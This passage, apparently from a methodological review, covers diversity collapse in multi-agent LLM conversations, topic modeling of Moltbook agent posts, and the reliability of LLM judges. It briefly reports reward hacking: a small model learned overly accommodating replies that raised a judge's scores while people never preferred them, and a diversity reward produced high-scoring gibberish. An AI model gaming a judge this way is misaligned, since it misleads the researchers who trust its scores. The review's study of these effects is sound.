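No single measure is enough. Distance from the start would stay constant if a run stopped moving, but also if it kept circling its starting point. Diversity within runs can also rise while diversity across runs falls. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), groups of models debated proposals for new ideas. The proposals became more varied over the rounds of a session, but the pool of ideas from many sessions still narrowed.

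### What happened over 1,000 rounds

The last 500 rounds were at an average cosine distance of 0.192 from the first ten. The distance grew early in the run and then leveled off at a value that the first 50 rounds partly predicted. In the second half it rose by only 0.0011 per 100 rounds, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the agents kept using new words.

A conversation can stay as varied as before even after the distance stops growing, so the Vendi score is a more direct test of collapse. It fell from 0.716 in the first third of a run to 0.696 in the last third. Each calculation used ten short blocks of text, so the effective number of meanings fell from about 7.2 to 7.0. The confidence interval excludes zero, but the decline is very small.

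I would give more weight to the results from a topic model, which don't depend on embeddings, than to the distance of 0.192. The effective number of topics in an interval fell from 2.38 in the first 100 rounds to 1.65 in the last 100, and neighboring intervals became more alike. Kong and colleagues repeated the analysis with six settings for the number of topics and ten random starting points for each, and the range of topics narrowed all 60 times.

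### What does a distance of 0.192 mean?

Putting ten rounds into one embedding makes distances smaller. Suppose that any two messages in a run have a cosine of 0.5, however far apart they occur, so the run neither drifts nor narrows. If we average the embeddings of ten messages from the start and ten from later on, the cosine between the two averages is (10 × 0.5) ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.91. Averaging cancels what is specific to each message and keeps what they share, so the distance drops from 0.5 to 0.09 even though the conversation is exactly as varied as before.

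Kong and colleagues' program embeds text in chunks of up to 25,000 characters and averages the chunks' embeddings. Embedding thousands of words at once probably has a similar effect to averaging messages. When the researchers embedded single messages instead, the models' 92nd message was at a distance of 0.458 from the first, more than twice the pooled figure of 0.192. The two figures come from different sets of models and conversations of different lengths, so pooling may not explain the whole difference.

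The 0.192 figure alone therefore can't show that the runs stayed close to where they began. But pooling applies equally to early and late intervals, so it doesn't explain why the distance stops growing.

To check that the distances reflect meaning, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 rate the similarity of 200 pairs of intervals without seeing the distances. The ratings fell as distance rose, with correlations of −0.86 and −0.72. This supports using the distances to rank pairs by similarity, but not the judgment that 0.192 is small. The main claim also concerns change within a run, but the pairs were drawn from all 15 runs together. Only 6.6% of possible pairs come from the same run, or about 13 in a sample of 200.

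### Is Reddit a fair comparison?

Human conversation offers a scale for these numbers. Kong and colleagues took 2,000 random threads from discussion forums on Reddit and measured how far each comment was from the first one. They did the same with the models' messages:

| | Distance at message 2 | Distance at message 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.690 | 0.748 |
| Models | 0.283 | 0.458 |

The gap is already 0.407 at the second message, before any collapse could have occurred, and it shrinks to 0.290 by the 92nd. Over that span, the models moved away from their first message by another 0.175, compared with 0.058 for Reddit. The early gap is probably large because many Reddit comments answer the original post and not each other, so the second comment may have little to do with the first. These figures show that a crowd of commenters is more varied than three copies of a model, but not that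 people keep exploring after models have stopped.

Message length accounts for part of the gap. The gap averaged 0.327 across all messages, and adjusting for length reduced it to 0.250 or 0.209, depending on the adjustment used.

A smaller comparison controls for both length and topic. The researchers gave the models six questions from the forum r/AskReddit and compared 20,000 tokens of their conversation with 20,000 tokens of the human thread, in windows of 200 tokens. The average distance from the first window was 0.507 for people and 0.367 for models, and it was higher for people on all six questions. The normalized Vendi score was 0.562 for people and 0.249 for models. With 20 pieces of text in each calculation, those scores are equivalent to about 11 distinct meanings for people and 5 for models. Over the conversation, the human score rose by 0.025 and the models' score fell by 0.015.

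The threads still differ from the model conversations in having many speakers. Adjusting for this reduced the gap in distance from 0.140 to 0.126 and the gap in Vendi score from 0.313 to 0.225. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment is not equivalent to matching the number of speakers. Three people talking for several hours would be a closer comparison, especially since r/AskReddit questions often invite unrelated anecdotes. The matched threads provide good evidence that model conversations are less varied, but the evidence that they also narrow faster is weaker.

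### Thirteen attempts to restore diversity

The researchers tried 13 kinds of intervention, and none reliably produced broader conversation that still made sense. They changed the prompts, message length, memory, number of agents and software framework, and mixed different models in one conversation. They also inserted unrelated passages every 30 rounds, which shifted the conversation only temporarily.

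Removing the long-term memory from GPT-4-mini reduced the distance between runs by 0.178, even though old messages in memory could plausibly keep a conversation on the same topics. A mixed group of GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 was no more diverse than groups of a single model, which is also the opposite of what one might expect.

No tested remedy worked consistently, but most conditions had only three runs per model, which is too few to rule out useful effects. Running Phi-4 in AutoGen, a framework for conversations between agents, raised its distance from the start by 0.200, enough to roughly double the baseline, but the p-value was 0.06. An explicit instruction to avoid earlier topics and styles raised GPT-4-mini's distance by 0.089, with a p-value of 0.30 after correction for multiple comparisons. Either increase could be due to chance.

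### When a diversity score misleads

Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. Raising it from 0 to 2 had these effects:

| Measure | Phi-4 | GPT-4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative vocabulary | about 36 times larger | about 21 times larger |
| Distance from the start | 0.15 → 0.02 | 0.11 → 0.03 |
| Distance between runs | 0.45 → 0.02 | 0.27 → 0.04 |

The models were producing strings of unrelated word fragments, in Phi-4's case by the second round, though someone who counted words would conclude that they had become enormously creative. An encoder probably gives long jumbles of fragments similar representations, which would explain why the distances nearly vanished. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna didn't show the same collapse in both distances, so the effect depends on the model.

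Reinforcement learning gave a misleading result in the opposite direction. The researchers trained the small model Qwen-7B during the conversation. At each step the model wrote six candidate messages, and the training rewarded those that differed most from recent messages, from the opening rounds and from what the other agents were writing. The distance between runs rose by 0.259, the only significant improvement that any intervention produced on that measure.

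The transcripts were nonsense. One run repeated variations of "next step" in English and Chinese, while another produced fragments about mathematical transformations. The runs were far apart because each produced different nonsense. Distance from the start also rose by 0.403, but most of the increase came from an early jump. Measured from the second interval instead of the first, the increase was 0.094 and no longer significant.

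A new kind of gibberish can score as high on embedding distance as a new idea, so a diversity score based on that distance should be paired with a check that the text makes sense. In this case, reading a few transcripts was enough to check.

### Is conversation the cause?

Kong and colleagues also ran a single agent that read only its own earlier output. Its distance from the start rose and leveled off in much the same way as in the three-agent version, and the two did not differ significantly for any of the four models. Conversation is therefore not necessary for the plateau, and agents giving in to each other can't fully explain it. The researchers also tested an explanation of this kind directly by altering Llama 3 8B's internal activity to make it less likely to agree. This cut its measured bias toward agreement by 58% but left the diversity of its conversations unchanged.

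They propose that because a model's output becomes its input, patterns that are already common become more likely to recur. As evidence, they report that 92% of the words most common early in a run were still in use near round 200, compared with 17% of the rarest. Any long text would show some gap like this, because a word that occurs once is less likely to return than one that occurs a hundred times. More specific evidence comes from Llama 3 8B, where some components looked up what had followed a word earlier in the conversation and made the same continuation more likely.

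Models don't need assistant training to fall into repetition either. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected two base models, which had no assistant training, and gave them no instructions. Each model received only the other's latest output. Of 50 conversations, each started with a different sentence, 35 fell into repetition within 25 turns. One that began with train stations at night ended in a list of local shops. This repetition was cruder than in Kong and colleagues' runs, where new words kept appearing.

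Interaction can still have an effect even though a lone model also levels off. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, separated the effect of interaction from what agents do alone by running the same 25 agents together and alone. The agents had assigned personas and opinions and discussed four contested topics for ten rounds. Another model scored each agent's stance from −1 to 1. Agents working alone lost 44% of the variance in their stances on average, but groups ended with less variance still in 98 of 108 comparisons.

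Variance alone can't show what kind of agreement a group reached, because it is zero whether everyone is neutral or everyone is strongly in favor. In 53 of the group runs, every agent that still held a stance was on the same side. The models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the study measured opinions rather than subject matter. Still, a multi-agent experiment needs a solo version for comparison, because without one, the 44% in this study would have looked like an effect of the group.

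### Telephone games and repeated rewriting

Simpler loops make it easier to see how instructions affect convergence. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, a model received a human-written text and passed its own version to a new instance, which did the same, for 50 steps. The instruction was to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers ran chains from 20 texts with six models and tracked toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

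They measured attraction by how little the final text depended on the first one. For example, if the best prediction of final positivity across many chains is 0.3 + 0.4 × initial positivity, the slope is 0.4 and the strength of attraction is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The attractor is the value that the formula leaves unchanged, which is 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5. A text that starts at −0.5 would reach 0.1 after one chain and 0.34 after a second, then continue to approach 0.5.

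Attraction was strongest for "continue", weaker for "take inspiration" and weakest for "rephrase". It was also stronger for toxicity than for the other properties, and texts quickly became almost entirely non-toxic. Comparing models after a single step could be misleading. In one condition, Mistral 7B was less toxic than Llama 3 8B at first, but after nine steps Llama was much less toxic.

The result suggests that freedom can make a model's own tendencies more visible, which fits the strong end states of conversations without a topic. But a high strength score shows only that the final texts don't depend on the first one. Completely random final texts would also have a slope of 0 and a strength of 1. To know whether the final texts converged, as they clearly did for toxicity, one also has to look at their spread.

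Models also settle into repetition when they paraphrase a text over and over, though this task leaves them much less freedom than conversation does. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that over 15 rounds of paraphrasing, models fell into a small set of recurring versions. Alternating between prompts or models disrupted the cycles only slightly. Changing the task made a much larger difference in Tacheny's comparison of paraphrasing with negation. After 50 steps of paraphrasing, the rescaled similarity to the original sentence was about 0.75, while with negation it stayed mostly below 0.2. The experiment used one small model and one opening sentence. The paraphrases formed five clusters, two or one, depending on how tightly Tacheny defined a cluster.

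These studies define "convergence" differently, so the same loop can score high on one measure and low on another. A paraphrasing chain that stays near its original sentence converges by Tacheny's definition, because successive versions are alike. In the telephone game it would show weak attraction, because the ending still depends on the beginning. A chain that always ended at the same subject, far from its opening text, would show strong attraction but would count as diverse under Kong and colleagues' measure, which is distance from the start.

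## How are the topics of unprompted text found, and are they stable?

Kong and colleagues used a topic model and found that the range of topics narrowed in all 60 combinations of settings and starting points, a result that only required counting topics. Anyone who claims that a model tends to write about religion or programming also has to trust the topics themselves, and there is no official list to check them against. Researchers mainly find topics either by grouping similar texts and then working out what each group is about, or by having a language model name the subject of each text.

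### Grouping first, naming later

BERTopic, a software package by Maarten Grootendorst, is widely used for the first approach. *Decoding Funded Research* (2025) describes its four steps: compute an embedding for each text, reduce the embeddings to fewer dimensions, group texts that lie close together, and list the words that distinguish each group.

For the second step, BERTopic normally uses UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection). UMAP links each text to its nearest neighbors, then places the texts in a space with fewer dimensions so that linked texts stay close together. It preserves neighborhoods much better than long distances, so the gap between two remote groups on a UMAP plot is a poor measure of how different their texts are.

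The third step uses HDBSCAN, a clustering method that finds regions where texts are densely packed. Its most important setting is the minimum cluster size. Suppose a region holds 50 poems, which split into 30 about the sea and 20 about grief when the density threshold is raised. With a minimum of 15, the poems can become two topics. If the minimum is 25, there are too few grief poems for a separate topic, so all 50 can stay in one. Texts in sparse areas get no topic.

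Finally, BERTopic joins the texts in each group and weights every word:

**weight = count in the group × ln(1 + average words per group ÷ count in all groups)**

Suppose there are 100 groups averaging 1,000 words each. If "the" occurs 60 times in each group, its weight in each is 60 × ln(1 + 1,000 ÷ 6,000) ≈ 9. If "sermon" occurs 10 times in one group and nowhere else, its weight there is 10 × ln(1 + 1,000 ÷ 10) ≈ 46. "Sermon" therefore helps to name that group's topic, even though "the" occurs six times as often there.

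*Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models* (2025) attributes the variation between BERTopic runs to UMAP and HDBSCAN, because the last step always gives the same words for the same group. The main settings have these effects:

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| Neighbors per text in UMAP | A low number brings out small local groups, and a high number brings out broad ones |
| Minimum cluster size in HDBSCAN | A low minimum gives many narrow topics, and a high one gives a few broad topics |
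| Random seed | It determines UMAP's random choices, which can change the groups |
| Treatment of unclustered texts | Leaving them out or forcing them into the nearest topic changes each topic's share |

*ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) used a minimum cluster size of 541 and found six clusters in about 271,000 Reddit texts from education communities. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, found 118 clusters in 20,040 posts from Moltbook, the social site for AI agents, with a minimum size of 15. The difference in minimum size probably explains much of the difference in the number of clusters, though the material was different too.

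### What do agents post about on Moltbook?

*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) is the largest of the Moltbook topic studies, covering 2.19 million posts from the site's first 61 days. Of these posts, 62.8% were short machine-readable commands, mostly for creating units of cryptocurrency tokens. Ayan filtered out the commands before looking for topics, which left 815,735 posts with text.

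In a trial on 100,000 posts, density clustering left 52% without a topic. UMAP also failed to finish within six hours on the full set. Ayan therefore reduced the embeddings with principal component analysis and switched to *k-means*, where the researcher chooses the number of clusters, k. The program starts with k centers, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its texts, and repeats. K-means assigns every text to a topic, even when the fit is poor.

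With 300 clusters, 29.2% of the posts were about AI agents and their tools, 10.6% about cryptocurrency and finance, 8.7% about Moltbook itself, and 7.4% about consciousness, identity and memory. Another 35.8% belonged to a "long tail" of smaller subjects such as food, sports and quantum physics. Ayan also tried 200 and 400 clusters, and the ten largest topics had similar themes each time. This suggests that the broad themes are stable, but it doesn't show that the same posts stayed together.

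A topic's share also depends on whether it is calculated from all posts or only from those that were clustered. Consciousness, identity and memory make up 7.4% of the posts that Ayan clustered, but 2.8% of all posts collected. Price and colleagues' largest topic, 644 posts in Chinese, makes up 9.1% of the posts that received a topic but 3.2% of the total, because HDBSCAN left 64.6% of posts unclustered.

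Two other teams applied BERTopic to Moltbook: Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, and Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*. The number of topics varied greatly:

| Study | Period in 2026 | Posts | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and colleagues | January 28 – February 8 | 20,040 | 118 |
| Brach and colleagues | January 27 – February 7 | up to 232,000 | more than 60 |
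| Dube and colleagues | January 27 – February 18 | 289,658 (English only) | 733 |
| Ayan | January 27 – March 29 | 815,735 | 300 |

Price's and Brach's teams studied almost the same twelve days. One team had less than a tenth as many posts as the other but found nearly twice as many topics, so a topic count is a poor measure of how varied the discussion was. The themes were more consistent. Both studies found cryptocurrency, agents' memory, consciousness and an invented religion called Crustafarianism.

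How much agents appear to write about themselves also depends on whether researchers count topics or posts. In Dube and colleagues' study, topics about the agents themselves made up 10.4% of topics but 21.3% of posts.

Some topics are products of the method. Price and colleagues found two whose posts consisted entirely of lobster emoji. Their encoder couldn't represent the emoji, so all 116 posts had the same embedding, but HDBSCAN still divided them into two topics.

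### Did the agents choose these subjects?

Ayan could not tell which agents acted on their own and which had a person directing or writing for them. The filter for token commands doesn't solve this, because a person can also ask an agent to write about consciousness. Ayan warns that this limits claims about emergent agent behavior, and Price and colleagues avoid claims about who was behind the posts.

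Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use the timing of posts to separate autonomous activity from human influence. OpenClaw, the software that runs most Moltbook agents, wakes each agent at regular intervals, while a person may prompt one at any time. For each of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classified the 15.3% of authors with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced. Li also traced six themes that had attracted wide attention, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

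A 44-hour shutdown made it possible to test whether irregular posting is linked to human involvement. Agents needed new login credentials afterward, so those with attentive owners should have returned first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7% had irregular timing, which supports the link.

But an agent that wakes regularly may not post regularly. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time, the ratio Li used is √(1 − p), or about 0.71 for an agent that posts half the time. The ratio falls below 0.5 only for agents that post on more than three-quarters of their wakings, so Li's method probably misses many autonomous agents. It can also count human-directed agents as autonomous, because an owner can tell an agent to promote something on a regular schedule. Li found no significant association between timing and signs of human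 direction in the text, such as promotional language.

Moltbook posts have no assigned topic, but the agents that write them have already been given a great deal of text. Dube and colleagues inspected one representative OpenClaw agent and counted about 25,300 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and other material that came before any post it might answer. A 200-token post made up less than 0.8% of what the model read. The agent's identity file included the line "You're becoming someone," which could explain posts about selfhood. Dube and colleagues matched the files to the posts but did not test whether changing the files changed the topics, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

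### How to measure agreement between two clusterings

Topic numbers are arbitrary, so topic 4 in one run may be topic 9 in the next. Researchers therefore check whether two texts that share a topic in one run also share one in the next.

Suppose one run sorts six texts into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another sorts them into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Six texts form 15 pairs. The first run puts 6 pairs together and the second puts 7 together, and 4 of these pairs are the same: 1–2, 4–5, 4–6 and 5–6. By chance we would expect 6 × 7 ÷ 15 = 2.8 shared pairs. The *adjusted Rand index* corrects for this:

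**adjusted Rand index = (shared pairs − chance) ÷ (average number of pairs per run − chance)**

In this example, the index is (4 − 2.8) ÷ (6.5 − 2.8) ≈ 0.32. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Only one text changed groups, but in a set this small that affects many of the pairs.

Unclustered texts can make the index misleading. For example, two runs on 100 texts might leave the same 65 unclustered and each divide the other 35 into seven topics of five, with no two texts sharing a topic in both runs. If we count the unclustered texts as one group, the index is 0.94, even though the runs group the other 35 texts completely differently. This would be a serious problem with as many unclustered posts as Price and colleagues had.

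### Do the topics change with the seed?

*TriTopic* (2026), which proposes a new topic-modeling method, reports that standard methods often reach an adjusted Rand index of only about 0.72 between runs. For comparison, if 100 texts form two equal topics and four texts from each switch places, the index is 0.70. With many topics of equal size, about 15% of the texts would have to move at random to lower it to 0.72. Such a change could easily leave the main themes intact, but it might undermine a claim about one small topic. The figure comes from researchers promoting a rival method, and it will vary with the texts and settings.

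Fixing the seed usually makes a run repeatable. In tests for *ibUMAP* (2026), umap-learn, a common UMAP program, gave identical output every time with a fixed seed. Without a fixed seed, none of the programs tested gave identical output across five runs on any dataset. Even with a fixed seed, cuML, a version for graphics processors, gave a different result on the first of five runs for one of 71 datasets. Others can use a fixed seed to reproduce a result, but not to check whether it is typical.

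A better check is to change only the seed. *BERTopic-Virality Prioritisation* (2026) did this ten times for one of its collections of social media posts. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) compared each topic with those from five other seeds to find topics that did not reappear. Its matching method allowed topics to split or merge, which is useful when a researcher cares more about whether a theme exists than about its exact boundaries.

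The Reddit study of education communities used a weaker check, varying the requested number of topics from 10 to 15. Five of the six runs gave identical results, but HDBSCAN had found only six clusters in those five. BERTopic uses the requested number to merge topics when there are too many, so it had nothing to merge. The agreement is therefore little evidence of what another seed would have produced, although the study presents it as evidence of a single stable solution.

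Stable topics can also be wrong. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) created 50 collections of texts from known topics and fitted each 50 times with latent Dirichlet allocation, an older method that treats each text as a mixture of topics. The fits generally agreed with each other more than with the known topics. The true topics of Moltbook posts or a model's free writing aren't known, so agreement across seeds can't establish that a topic is right, although it is necessary for trusting one.

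### Five clusters of 1,000 conversations

The number of clusters can also affect what a study appears to find. In an informal experiment from February 2026, an analyst gave DeepSeek V3 the 1,000 longest conversations from a public dataset and asked after each one which part of the model felt most alive. The analyst embedded the answers, reduced them to 50 dimensions with UMAP, and tried several methods for choosing the number of clusters. Four of the methods gave five clusters. The analyst then used k-means to sort the answers into five groups and tentatively interpreted these as attractors.

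The agreement between the four methods is some reason to choose five clusters, but they all used the same UMAP output, so any distortion in it could have affected them all. K-means will also divide any set of texts into five clusters when set to do so, even if there are no gaps between the clusters.

The choice of conversations clearly influenced the clusters. About 20% of the conversations were close to pornographic, and one cluster of answers was sensual. A simple classifier could predict an answer's cluster from the conversation alone with a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One reader suggested asking a very different question to see whether the same clusters returned. Until someone does that, the clusters are best understood as five kinds of answer to one leading question.

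### How Clio clusters conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for studying real conversations with Claude without having staff read them. The system finds topics by clustering and labels them with a language model. Claude first summarizes each conversation in at most two sentences by answering a question, such as what task the user wanted done. An encoder embeds these summaries, and k-means groups them. Another Claude model then reads 50 summaries from a cluster and the 50 nearest from outside it, and writes a name that distinguishes the cluster from its neighbors.

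The system next arranges the clusters into a hierarchy. It embeds the cluster names and descriptions and divides the clusters into neighborhoods of about 40. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighborhood, removes duplicates, assigns every cluster to a category, and renames the categories to fit their contents. The process repeats until a few top categories remain. With three layers, 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 categories at the top, the middle layer has about 100.

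A conversation's topic therefore depends on the layer. In a public dataset, one user asked for concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real". This request was grouped under deep philosophical questions about reality and life in the lowest layer, but under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields" in the top layer, together with a question about graphics processors. A reader of only the top layer could not tell how much philosophy the dataset contained.

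The first question also affects the clusters, because they can only reflect what the summaries mention. Asking about the user's task would produce different clusters from the same conversations than asking about the user's tone.

Tamkin and colleagues preferred k-means because conversations seemed to vary continuously, without clear gaps. They don't publish their values of k, since knowing them could help people keep coordinated misuse too small for Clio to detect as a separate cluster. For general analysis, they protect privacy by discarding clusters with too few conversations or accounts, so rare behavior may be missing from the results.

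Clio sorted 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations with known subjects into the correct one of 20 categories. On artificial conversations about harmful subjects, it sorted 84% correctly into 18 categories. The researchers supplied the top categories in both tests, so the figures measure how well Clio sorts conversations into known subjects, not whether it would find the same categories on its own in two separate runs.

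### What do models write about from a neutral opening?

Kwon and Zou had a model label each text directly, without clustering. They wrote 36 openings in six styles, including "Actually,", "Let's think step by step.", "I want to talk about something.", "This paper discusses" and single punctuation marks. Sixteen open models from four families each produced 16,000 continuations of up to 4,096 tokens, or 256,000 texts in total. About 6.8% of the texts became repetitive, and the researchers cut these off where the repetition began.

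GPT-OSS-120B then gave each text a category and a subcategory in its own words. Kwon and Zou excluded the 3.8% that it marked as unknown or failed to label. The remaining texts covered a wide range, with 123 categories of at least 50 texts each. The families differed considerably:

| Family | Programming and mathematics | Religion | Programming texts at advanced or expert level |
|---|---|---|---|
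| GPT-OSS | 51.7% | under 0.05% | 68.2% |
| Qwen | 22.7% | 2.6% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek | 19.9% | 4.6% | 56.4% |
| Llama | lowest of the four | 1.9% | 27.6% |

Llama's most common subject was literature, at 9.1%, and it also wrote a good deal about psychology and philosophy.

A GPT-OSS model was labeling text from its own family, so Kwon and Zou had Gemini and Claude models relabel 32,768 of the texts. After the researchers merged variants such as "sport" and "sports", any two labelers agreed on 72 to 75% of the texts, and all three agreed on 63.3%. Many disagreements were between neighboring subjects, such as medicine and biology. Programming and mathematics together made up more than 50% of GPT-OSS's texts according to every labeler, so that finding is secure. The difference in difficulty is less secure, because it shrank when Gemini graded the texts instead of Claude.

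The check with a second embedding model tests only the maps of the texts, because the percentages don't use embeddings. The maps from the two models looked very similar, but Kwon and Zou also changed the number of UMAP neighbors from 5 to 8 to make them easier to compare. A different embedding model can therefore produce a similar map, though perhaps not with the original settings.

Embeddings provide separate evidence that the model families differ. A simple classifier identified a text's model family from its embedding 80.4% of the time. Always guessing Qwen would be right about 44% of the time, because seven of the 16 models are from Qwen. The classifier also identified the exact model for 49.6% of texts, compared with about 6% by chance, and most of its mistakes confused closely related models.

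The choice of openings within each style mattered little. When Kwon and Zou repeatedly split the openings in half, the distributions of subjects differed by an average of only 0.064 on a scale from 0 to 1. Style mattered more, with openings such as "This study analyzes" leading to more medicine and biology, and phrases like "Let's think step by step." favoring mathematics and programming. An opening can suggest a subject without naming it, so a different mix of styles would have changed the percentages.

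### The effect of the chat template

The most important setting in this experiment is that it leaves out the *chat template*, the standard format that marks which words come from the user and where the assistant's reply begins. Without it, the model continues the opening as it might continue a web page or a textbook.

When Kwon and Zou put the template back, the models often gave a short reply asking what the user wanted. For example, a model could answer "Let's think step by step." with "What would you like to think through step by step?" Such replies have hardly any topic to classify. They are a sensible response to an unclear message, and they come from training models to work out what a user wants.

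The template also matters when the request is clear. Kwon and Zou asked 14 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. With the template, most answers described time as a river or a weaver. Without it, they also described time as a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow. A study that used only the template would miss much of this variety.

Kwon and Zou found that, given these 36 openings and no chat template, GPT-OSS writes about programming or mathematics roughly half the time. This finding is narrower than the paper's title, which refers to what models "think about". The pattern probably reflects GPT-OSS's training, but it doesn't establish a lasting interest that would also appear in ordinary chats. How often a model writes about a topic also doesn't measure its knowledge of that topic. GPT-OSS wrote about law in less than 0.2% of its texts, but Kwon and Zou point out that it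 isn't necessarily worse than the other models on legal benchmarks.

Whether to use the chat template depends on the research question. Removing it can expose material that a chat would hide, such as the links to personal accounts in Llama's output. Someone who wants to know what users will see should keep the template, even if the model's most common response to a neutral opening is a question.

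## Can another model be trusted to label the behavior?

Many large studies depend on language models to label behavior because nobody can read a million messages. Researchers ask models to judge whether an agent is planning, whether a conversation has become spiritual or, in Ko and Geiping's debates, how much one model flatters another. Kwon and Zou's language-model labelers often disagreed even about the subject of a text, which is one of the easier things to label.

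### What the judge works from

Before an LLM judge can label anything, the researcher has to write a *codebook* (the list of labels with their definitions), choose a unit and a scale, write the prompt, and decide how to combine the labels into a result. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, labeled 27,803 recorded runs of agents built on 80 models. These agents had tasks, but the labels describe how they worked and not how well they did. Lopez-Sola and colleagues made very different choices for their self-play conversations:

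| Choice | Zhao and colleagues | Lopez-Sola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Codebook | 10 groups of behavior, divided into 46 actions | 6 phases of a conversation |
| Unit | One step of a run, meaning a single model output | A whole conversation, or a window of 14 messages |
| Scale | Present or absent, for each group | One phase from 1 to 6 |
| Prompt | Includes the eight preceding steps as context | Names the phenomenon and describes each phase |
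| Aggregation | 211 features per run, such as how often planning follows reasoning | Runs that end in phase 5 or 6 count as "bliss" |

Zhao and colleagues' judge, GPT-OSS-120B, had to quote 3 to 15 words from the step to support every label. This rules out invented evidence, but the judge can still misread what it quotes.

A behavior's rate can depend on whether it is counted per run or per message, even if every label stays the same. Suppose there are 100 runs of 30 messages each, and the behavior occurs in exactly one message in each of 20 runs. The behavior appears in 20% of runs but 0.7% of messages.

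### Agreement beyond chance

The usual check is to have a person label a sample and compare the results. Simple percentages are misleading when a behavior is rare. Suppose a person and a judge each flag 10 of 100 runs, and 5 of these are the same runs. They agree on 90 runs, the 5 that both flagged and the 85 that neither did. But two labelers who each flagged 10 runs at random would agree on about 82%, because 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

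**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44. If each had flagged 50 runs and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. A negative kappa means that they agreed less often than expected by chance.

### Some labels are much harder than others

Zhao and colleagues compared their judge with one person on 56 steps from eight runs. A selection of the results (the counts for "both" follow from the other columns):

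| Behavior | Steps the person marked | Steps the judge marked | Steps both marked | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 11 | 5 | 4 | 0.43 |
| Executing | 41 | 34 | 28 | 0.25 |
| Planning | 11 | 22 | 7 | 0.22 |
| Reasoning | 8 | 18 | 4 | 0.14 |
| Grounding | 16 | 23 | 8 | 0.11 |
| Memory | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Evaluating | 7 | 9 | 0 | −0.16 |

The judge marked planning in 22 steps, and the person agreed on only 7 of them. They marked none of the same steps as evaluating. With so few steps, each kappa is uncertain. Because only one person labeled the steps, it is hard to tell whether the disagreement came from the judge's mistakes or from vague definitions.

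Features built from these labels were still very consistent. When the researchers split each model's runs on a task into two random halves, the share of planning labels had a reliability of 0.96. This is compatible with the low kappa, because a judge that mistakes some habit of phrasing for planning will make the same mistake in both halves. Zhao and colleagues rank Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 among the most "planful" models. The ranking probably reflects a real difference between models, but it is much less certain that a person would call that difference planning.

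Judges can do far better with a tightly defined labeling scheme. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) had a judge and two people rate 200 conversations on ordered scales with detailed definitions. Kappas between the judge and each person were 0.81 to 0.89, close to the 0.89 to 0.92 between the two people. These are weighted kappas, which give partial credit for near misses, so they aren't directly comparable with Zhao and colleagues' values.

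*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) tested several kinds of judgment on the same 50 samples of everyday dialogue. The ratings of the best judge, Claude Opus 4.5, correlated with people's ratings at 0.34 for intention, 0.35 for style, and above 0.5 for similarity of meaning and completeness of information. With 50 samples, a correlation of 0.34 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.57, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A gap is plausible, though, because the judge could assess similarity and completeness by comparing a reply with what a person had said next. An open-ended conversation has no such reference text, so most labels for it are closer to intention and style.

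A judge that agrees well with people may stop doing so if someone trains a model to raise its scores. Gandhi and colleagues used the similarity and completeness scores as a reward for a small Qwen model. With reasoning allowed, its score rose to about 1.8 out of 2. Yet in 100 comparisons with human replies, people never preferred the trained model's reply, though they had preferred the original model's 36.5% of the time. The trained model had learned to write long, overly accommodating replies. The judge was also a small Qwen model, and the same tactics were less effective when Claude Opus 4.5 was the judge.

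### Judging a conversation as a whole

*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) used 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers who were told only to talk for at least 25 minutes. Afterward, the participants answered questions about how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well it went. LLM judges scored each conversation from 0 to 10. The highest correlation with the participants' answers was 0.32, from a model that listened to the recordings. The best model that read transcripts reached 0.28.

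The judges could tell extreme cases apart. Given one of the 91 most successful conversations and one of the 35 least successful, the two best judges scored the successful one higher more than 90% of the time. Always choosing the longer transcript was right for 83.2% of these pairs. On more ordinary pairs, no judge reached 70%, and choosing the longer transcript was right 61.3% of the time. A study that validates its judge only on obvious cases can therefore make the judge look much more accurate than it is.

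Showing a judge both conversations at once didn't reliably help. Two of the models chose whichever conversation came first about 90% of the time.

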